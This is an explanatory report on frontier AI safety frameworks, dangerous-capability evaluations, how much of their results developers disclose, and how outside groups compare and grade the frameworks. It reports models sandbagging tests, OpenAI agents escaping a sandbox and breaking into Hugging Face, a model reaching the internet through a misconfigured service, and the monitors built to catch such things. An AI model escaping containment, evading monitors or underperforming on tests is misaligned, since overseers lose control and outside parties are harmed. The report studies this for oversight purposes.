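# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the publication of dangerous-capability evaluation results

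## What safety frameworks and dangerous-capability evaluations are

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will test them for severe risks and what it will do if a test finds one. These risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on the computer systems a society depends on, and AI that escapes its developer's control. Developers call the tests dangerous-capability evaluations, and they publish some of the results when they release a new model. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Developers vary in how much they disclose about the tests, and researchers disagree about how much they should disclose.

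### From a test to a safeguard

Safety frameworks follow an if-then rule. The developer describes in advance a level of ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further. The safeguards consist of training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run a copy.

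For example, someone with enough expertise could probably build a biological weapon today, according to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and the worry is that a language model could supply that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. A developer might therefore set its threshold, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does, at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

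METR argued that if a new model reaches that level, its developer must ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with a weapon, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without its restrictions. A developer that cannot prevent this misuse should not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot prevent theft should secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security can prevent theft.

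That example illustrates the idea, but a developer can promise less. Anthropic's current policy, for instance, separates the safeguards the company plans to apply regardless of what its rivals do from a stricter set it recommends to the whole industry.

METR hoped the rule would suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only where tests showed real danger. It added the condition that the evaluations have to be accurate enough, and much of the later argument is about whether they are.

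### Kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could do, or help someone do, something severely harmful. There are four main kinds.

- **Question sets** are the cheapest. Specialists write questions about, say, why a laboratory procedure has failed, and the evaluator compares the model's answers with those of experts.
- **Agent tasks** give the model tools and a goal. It might get a command line and an instruction to break into a practice computer, and the evaluator checks whether it got in.
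- **Expert red-teaming** puts specialists in front of the model to try to extract dangerous help. They then judge how much that help would be worth to an attacker.
- **Uplift trials** measure people. One group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with other resources such as a search engine, and the difference between the groups is the uplift.

Developers combine several kinds of dangerous-capability evaluation. METR notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running uplift trials with novices, measuring how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

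An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what the biological threshold concerns, the help a model gives a person, but it is slow. Announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

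Testing therefore often cannot establish whether a model meets the "if" condition of the if-then rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because testing could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

Results also depend on whether the evaluator tests the model without its safety measures (pre-mitigation) or with them (post-mitigation). According to METR, OpenAI judged that pre-mitigation versions of deep research, its tool for long online investigations, were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Post-mitigation results show how well the safeguards work, but they give little idea of what the model could do if someone stole its weights and removed the safeguards.

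### Why a low score may mean a weak test

A model's first attempt at a task rarely shows its full ability. Elicitation is the effort to bring out that ability through better prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts, and the amount of effort can affect an evaluation's result more than any other factor.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test result that greatly understated a model's ability. On a public test of hacking skill, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

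A success therefore proves that the model has the ability, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that no evaluation using current methods can establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, because the evaluator only has to elicit the ability better than likely attackers could. The evaluator may also have advantages they lack, such as a copy of the model without safety training, though that advantage disappears if the weights leak. They think current evaluations fall short even of that standard. They see no such exception for a model that might pursue its own aims, because it could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

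Even on the milder view, how much weight a low score deserves depends on the effort put into the evaluation, and readers cannot tell what that effort was from the score alone.

### Framework, system card and risk report

Three kinds of document carry this information, and it is easy to confuse them.

The safety framework contains the thresholds and what the developer promises or plans to do about them. It applies to models that do not exist yet, and developers revise it when they see fit. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

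A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Most evaluation results appear in these reports. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal for legislation, describes a system card as a summary of the testing procedures, results and safeguards, published at deployment and updated if the model changes substantially.

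A risk report covers a developer's models and safeguards together, as of a given date. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. It acknowledges that the reports overlap heavily with its system cards. A risk report should add an argument about how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

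Risk reports are new. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered only the risk of models acting harmfully on their own. They judged that risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the first full report under its new policy in February 2026. Outside organizations can also write risk reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the AI agents that four participating companies use internally.

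Risk reports aren't tied to model releases, so they can cover a model that has no system card. In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### Six levels of detail

The statement "the developer published its evaluation results" is ambiguous, because a developer can disclose six separate things about a test. An invented example shows how much they differ.

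A developer might set its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without expert help. To test its new model, it could build 40 simulated networks and ask the model to reach a protected file in each.

| What the developer discloses | In this example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| That it ran the test | "We tested the model's hacking ability." | The developer looked. The result could be anything. |
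| The verdict | The model is below the threshold. | The developer's conclusion, to take on trust. |
| The scores | The model got into 9 of 40 networks; its predecessor got into 4. | The score has more than doubled. Whether 9 is a lot remains unclear. |
| The method | One attempt per network, a two-hour limit, refusals switched off, nobody defending the network. | A single attempt probably makes 9 too low. The missing defenders make the task easier than a real attack. |
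| The reasoning from scores to verdict | The developer had fixed 20 of 40 as its alarm point, on the advice of its security staff. | How far the model is from the alarm point, and a choice of number to argue with. |
| The test items and transcripts | All 40 networks, with a full log of each attempt. | Outsiders can rerun the test and see why the model failed. |

Suppose an outsider reads the logs and finds that in 8 of the 31 failures, a faulty tool cut the model off after it had already broken in. A fair score would then be closer to 17 than 9, and with several attempts per network the model might well score above 20. A reader who had only the verdict and the scores would have had no reason to suspect this.

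Developers do not have to disclose the levels in order. A developer can publish scores without the method, or explain its reasoning at length without giving the numbers. The last level carries the most obvious danger, because a log of a successful break-in shows readers how to repeat it. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

### From one policy to twelve

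METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies before Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. METR published its own explanation a week later. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the first policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic also committed to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

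METR presented voluntary promises as a first step that worried companies could take by themselves, and as practice for later regulation. It never thought such promises would be enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks over the following months.

Governments then took up the idea at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government pointed out that the signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. According to the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy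 a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

They also promised to be open about how they carried this out, with a broad exception. A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies were to give more detailed information to trusted parties, such as their home governments.

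Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025. In December, METR listed twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Well after the French summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

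### The competing names

Developers rarely use the same title for these documents. Anthropic calls its document a "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, a term people often use loosely for all of them. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI has a Risk Management Framework. METR's general term is "frontier AI safety policy". This report uses "safety framework", the term in the Seoul text.

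Two more names come from lawmaking. Anthropic used "secure development framework" in its 2025 proposal for a legal duty to publish, and compared such a framework to its own RSP and to the documents of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework" for the document it requires of large developers. A developer's legally required document can differ from its voluntary one. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, so a reader checking what the company has promised may need to read both that and the RSP.

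## What the frameworks contain

The twelve frameworks have different titles but similar parts. In its December 2025 comparison, METR identified nine elements that recur in them. Six companies included all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, included four.

### The nine elements

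| Element | What the developer sets out | How many have it | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would create a severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Weight security | How it will prevent theft of the model's weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of a model people can use | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold a model back because the safeguards are not ready | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
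| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model for the same reason | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | Who checks that it follows the framework | 12 | None |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 | None |

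More companies commit to oversight and to revising their frameworks than specify what would make them stop, and the fewest commit to eliciting a model's full ability in tests. The lack of an elicitation commitment matters most for Magic and xAI, which set thresholds but state no plan for elicitation. Either company could approve a model based on a weak test and still be following its own framework.

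The counts also group very different passages together. xAI bases its biological threshold on refusals and will deploy a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model able to explain how to build a weapon would pass if it refused often enough. For loss of control, xAI accepts a dishonesty rate below one half on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. METR counts these figures as thresholds, alongside other companies' descriptions of dangerous abilities.

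Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but Meta and G42 set thresholds only for biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere's framework addresses malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are closer to ordinary product harms than to catastrophes.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the version METR examined, has one of the broadest lists of dangerous capabilities. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum set of abilities the model would need for each. It calls these minimum sets critical capability levels. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

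Google DeepMind's levels for that last risk are only illustrative. A model reaches the first level if it is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reaches the second if the company still cannot rule this out when monitors read the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

METR's counts describe the end of 2025, and one is now out of date. METR listed Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Two months later, Anthropic replaced that version with one that has much narrower conditions. In May 2026, OpenAI published an additional document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as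 still the foundation of its approach.

### Who, compared with what, and how bad

Nearly all thresholds for biological weapons describe a model that gives someone significant help. They differ on who that person is, what the person could have done without the model, and how much damage has to follow. The table gives Anthropic's current wording, the wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's wording as METR quotes it. Google DeepMind's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

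| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the help must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with basic relevant training | The tools of 2021 | Creation of a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Nothing specified | For an expert, a highly dangerous new threat. With nobody involved, the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat |
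| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Nothing specified | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and using it |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 | A new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, without a world-leading specialist on the team |

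Suppose a model can guide a chemistry graduate through making enough of a known nerve agent to kill perhaps twenty people. This case fits the wording of OpenAI's High threshold, because the graduate counts as a novice and the threat is known, though OpenAI could reply that by "severe harm" it means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The case does not meet Anthropic's threshold, because the weapon lacks catastrophic potential. A far deadlier weapon would not meet it either if the model helped only with production and left the graduate with no means of using the agent. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on an estimate of how many people would try and how many would succeed.

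A different model might be useless to amateurs but able to help a group of recent PhDs with a few million dollars design a new pathogen. OpenAI's High threshold would not cover that group, but its Critical threshold would apply if the pathogen were dangerous enough. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would apply only if the model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit; speeding the team up would not be enough. The upper threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and substantial acceleration did count.

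The baseline against which a framework compares a new model determines whether the model's dangerous help counts when similar help is already easy to get. If a new model were exactly as good at biology as one that anybody can download, OpenAI would compare it with the tools of 2021, before such models existed, so all of its help would count. Amazon's threshold requires material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If the downloadable model counts as an existing tool, the new one adds nothing and stays below the threshold, and so might a long series of successors, each slightly better than the last. Meta's thresholds likewise depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

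A fixed baseline prevents that drift, but it also requires a developer to keep guarding a dangerous ability after a competitor has released a model that offers it without safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for that situation, and Anthropic rebuilt its whole policy around it.

### Anthropic's third version

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy paired each threshold with a standard of protection, which the company called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the 2023 pledge to hold back dangerous models regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that dropped the pledge. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4, from July, at the top.

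Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that an unconditional promise to pause could leave the world less safe because of a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

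The argument depends on two assumptions that Anthropic does not prove: that competitors would ignore its pause, and that the outcome is better if Anthropic is among the leaders. A reader who doubts either will find the old pledge more attractive.

Anthropic also had practical reasons for replacing its lists of required controls with a demand for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It found the lists too rigid when it wrote them for abilities that no model yet had, and it says it cannot specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It admits that people will disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

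For models that could help people make known biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both its own plan and its recommendations to the industry. Its plan and recommendations differ for novel biological weapons. The industry recommendation would probably mean security at roughly the fourth level on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute, so that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get dangerous help from the model or its stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend its present protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them.

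Version 2.2 of the policy listed cyber operations as a subject for further investigation. Version 3.4 has no cyber threshold and no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy now covers the two kinds of chemical and biological weapon, possible sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two new instruments, is a public list of Anthropic's goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them. It plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI systems to search the logs for security threats and misconduct by employees or models. It also aims to make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard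 commitments", but that it will try to avoid lowering one simply because it failed to reach it.

Anthropic's framework also requires Risk Reports. In them, Anthropic must assess the remaining risk and state whether it has crossed any of its thresholds and whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry. If it justifies going ahead partly on the ground that rivals' models create the danger anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to alert the public. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

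An appendix contains what remains of Anthropic's pledge to pause. Anthropic will delay a model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every relevant competitor can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. For a model that has crossed only a biological threshold, Anthropic promises protections but no delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

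A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches double its expected rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In version 2.2, the lower of two research thresholds was the ability to replace one entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic revised the new definition in April and again in July, when it excluded cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much. Outside review of Risk Reports also depends on this definition. It is compulsory if a report covers a highly capable model and has substantial redactions, or if the Trust asks for it.

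In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thought the safety levels were meant to force Anthropic either to keep its word when that became difficult or to admit that it hadn't. He argued that a company that judges its own arguments can always find one that convinces it. He also objected that nothing in the policy blocks a release, and that Anthropic no longer has to maintain the practical ability to pause.

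On the competitive argument, Mowshowitz granted that the new policy gives other laboratories a good incentive, since Anthropic will match them if they adopt strong protections, but he thought the old policy put more pressure on them because Anthropic was prepared to act alone. He also agreed with another critic, Peter Wildeford, that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't follow the rules it recommends even while it leads.

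Some of this criticism is overstated. Anthropic must still publish Risk Reports, and version 3.4 requires a designated officer to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. But the policy sets no fixed test that a model must pass to be approved, which is Mowshowitz's main complaint. His point about accountability also holds, because under the old rule outsiders could have shown that Anthropic had broken its word, whereas now they would have to argue that its reasoning was poor.

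### OpenAI's cyber thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept thresholds with prescribed consequences, and in August 2026 it had to apply the most severe of them. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly adds to existing ways of doing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model with Critical capability opens up an unprecedented way of doing harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

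Version 2 itself loosened the limit on which models OpenAI can release. OpenAI had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. Under version 2, it can release a High or even a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Section 4.3 of the framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

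OpenAI's decision process starts with automated tests, for which the company sets alarm levels in advance. It runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best available tools, and still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for experts to investigate further. The group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

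In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks, called zero-day exploits, at every level of severity and without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new strategy against a hardened target when given only a goal.

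In a separate post on cyber resilience, OpenAI explained that a model at the High level might already produce working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. So the Critical level differs from High mainly in requiring exploits against more systems, across a wider range of severity, and without a human involved.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on internal test results from the previous few days and on experts' assessments.

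This was not yet a finding that Astra had crossed the threshold, and section 3.3 of the framework, on threshold decisions, allows for further investigation before one is made. The opening of section 4 nevertheless calls for OpenAI to begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross. Section 4.4 also requires extra protection during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

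OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened security for its weights, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

For each Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 has High standards but no Critical ones. In section 4.4, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

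OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through rewarded trial and error. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. The company's largest planned run and many other Astra workloads remained on hold, but Astra work that met the new security rules continued. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run that it had paused.

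Whether this complied with the framework depends on how one reads the instruction to halt. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that its new requirements amounted to the missing specification. The framework also lists the instruction under safeguard "guidelines", a softer word than "commitments". However, on 18 August OpenAI still described updating the Preparedness Framework as a future step. The framework was supposed to supply a Critical standard, but none had been published, so outsiders could not check the new controls against one.

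On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the decision the same day. Section 3.3 applied again, this time as the basis for a positive finding.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 newer serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary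 user account full control.

These results are relevant to the part of the threshold about unknown flaws. They are impressive, but OpenAI's examples involve browser software and an operating system, while the threshold requires "many" critical systems. Section 3.3 allows the company to judge the evidence as a whole when it is incomplete in this way, and here OpenAI judged cautiously.

**The release decision.** In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which is the test for release in section 4.2. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security system instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra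 in none.

OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The framework lists this kind of restriction as trust-based access, which relies on choosing users who are unlikely to attempt severe harm. Other users would get a more restricted model. Axios noted OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

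Section 5.2 requires OpenAI to publish the scope of its tests, its reasons for deploying and, for a model this capable, information about the safeguards. OpenAI left most of this to the system card. It did not use section 4.3's clause on rivals, so its case for release depends entirely on the claim that the safeguards work.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

Astra's path was slow partly because of an accident involving other models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had released the agents to the public or asked them to attack Hugging Face. Version 2 requires much less of a High model during testing, when this harm occurred, than at release.

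OpenAI's monitoring had a corresponding gap. The company had concentrated on internal use of its strongest models and on their main reinforcement learning runs, and said on 18 August that it had not monitored every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

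OpenAI then replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, although OpenAI designed the system knowing what had gone wrong.

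A new incident on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet, despite the stricter isolation OpenAI had introduced over the summer. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account.

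Eight days after that escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which in industries such as aviation and nuclear power means a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

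By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of its life cycle to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments without live internet access, internal use by employees, and release to outsiders. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of the model's alignment. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and other controls.

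These new reviews are required whenever a model is about to gain more access, and they cover its behaviour and the surrounding protections as well as its ability. The thresholds in version 2 cover only ability, and a model that stays below them triggers nothing. The reviews fit what happened at Hugging Face better than another, lower cyber threshold would have. OpenAI said it had used the new approach to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model could meet the company's safety standards.

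The change also brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic, since both now rely on arguments for safety instead of the lists of controls they once hoped to use. Mowshowitz's question about who judges the argument applies to OpenAI too. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions between stages, with oversight from a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and systems. They will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, but the company will still decide whether a model moves to the next stage.

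## How frameworks are collected, compared and graded

Most outsiders won't have the access that OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations, so they have to judge a developer's plans from its published framework. Some researchers collect these frameworks, others describe what they have in common, and a few grade them. The grades get the most attention but are the easiest to misread, because they depend heavily on what the grader chose to count.

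### Collecting and describing

METR keeps a public index of company policies, including versions that companies have since replaced. It stresses that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it, and it hopes that easier access will lead to more comparison and criticism. METR also has some influence on how companies write these documents. It has drafted two example frameworks, which it calls illustrative, and it offers to talk to developers considering writing their own.

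Old versions matter because companies change their promises. A reader can compare version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy with version 3.0 to see which sentences about pausing were removed.

METR's *Common Elements* compares the twelve frameworks by quoting what each company wrote on each of the nine elements. It sets these passages beside the matching parts of California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR counts the companies that include each element but does not grade their frameworks.

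The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on the brief and lists the usual components as thresholds, safeguards, commitments to pause, governance, and ways of identifying and assessing risks. The Forum also pointed out that a framework has to prepare for abilities and risks that have not yet appeared, which makes it hard to say in advance what a good one should contain.

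Other researchers have used such comparisons to look for gaps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared frameworks with risk management standards to recommend what future standards for frontier AI should cover. Pistillo found that companies define their thresholds unclearly, and Robinson and Ginns found weak structures for governing risk.

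A reader can learn from a description that eleven companies have written something about protecting their model weights. But a paragraph of good intentions counts the same in it as three pages of procedures, and graders try to distinguish between the two.

### From rubrics to ratings

Two papers from 2024 proposed ways to grade frameworks but did not grade any. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggested seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and Titus suggested nine, including clarity and robustness. Stelling and colleagues object that criteria this broad leave unclear what a company would have to do to meet them. However, a broad criterion lets a grader mark down a plan that is detailed but weak, which is difficult to do with a checklist.

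Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that had already rated AI companies in 2024. In *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, SaferAI reported that every company was still far from 4 out of 5, its score for strong risk management. Those ratings covered everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. In July 2025, SaferAI released scores on 65 criteria, this time grading only the frameworks. Semafor covered these scores in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

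Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for the narrower scope. Large companies publish more, so counting everything would favour them. Model cards also vary in detail, even between models from the same company, and may record only what the company did on one occasion, whereas a framework is a standing commitment.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

The study covers the same twelve frameworks as METR's comparison. Its 65 criteria come from a risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), who adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

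The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each counts for a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has thought of, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it needs stronger safeguards.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring that checks whether they still work.
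- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object, and who audits the result.

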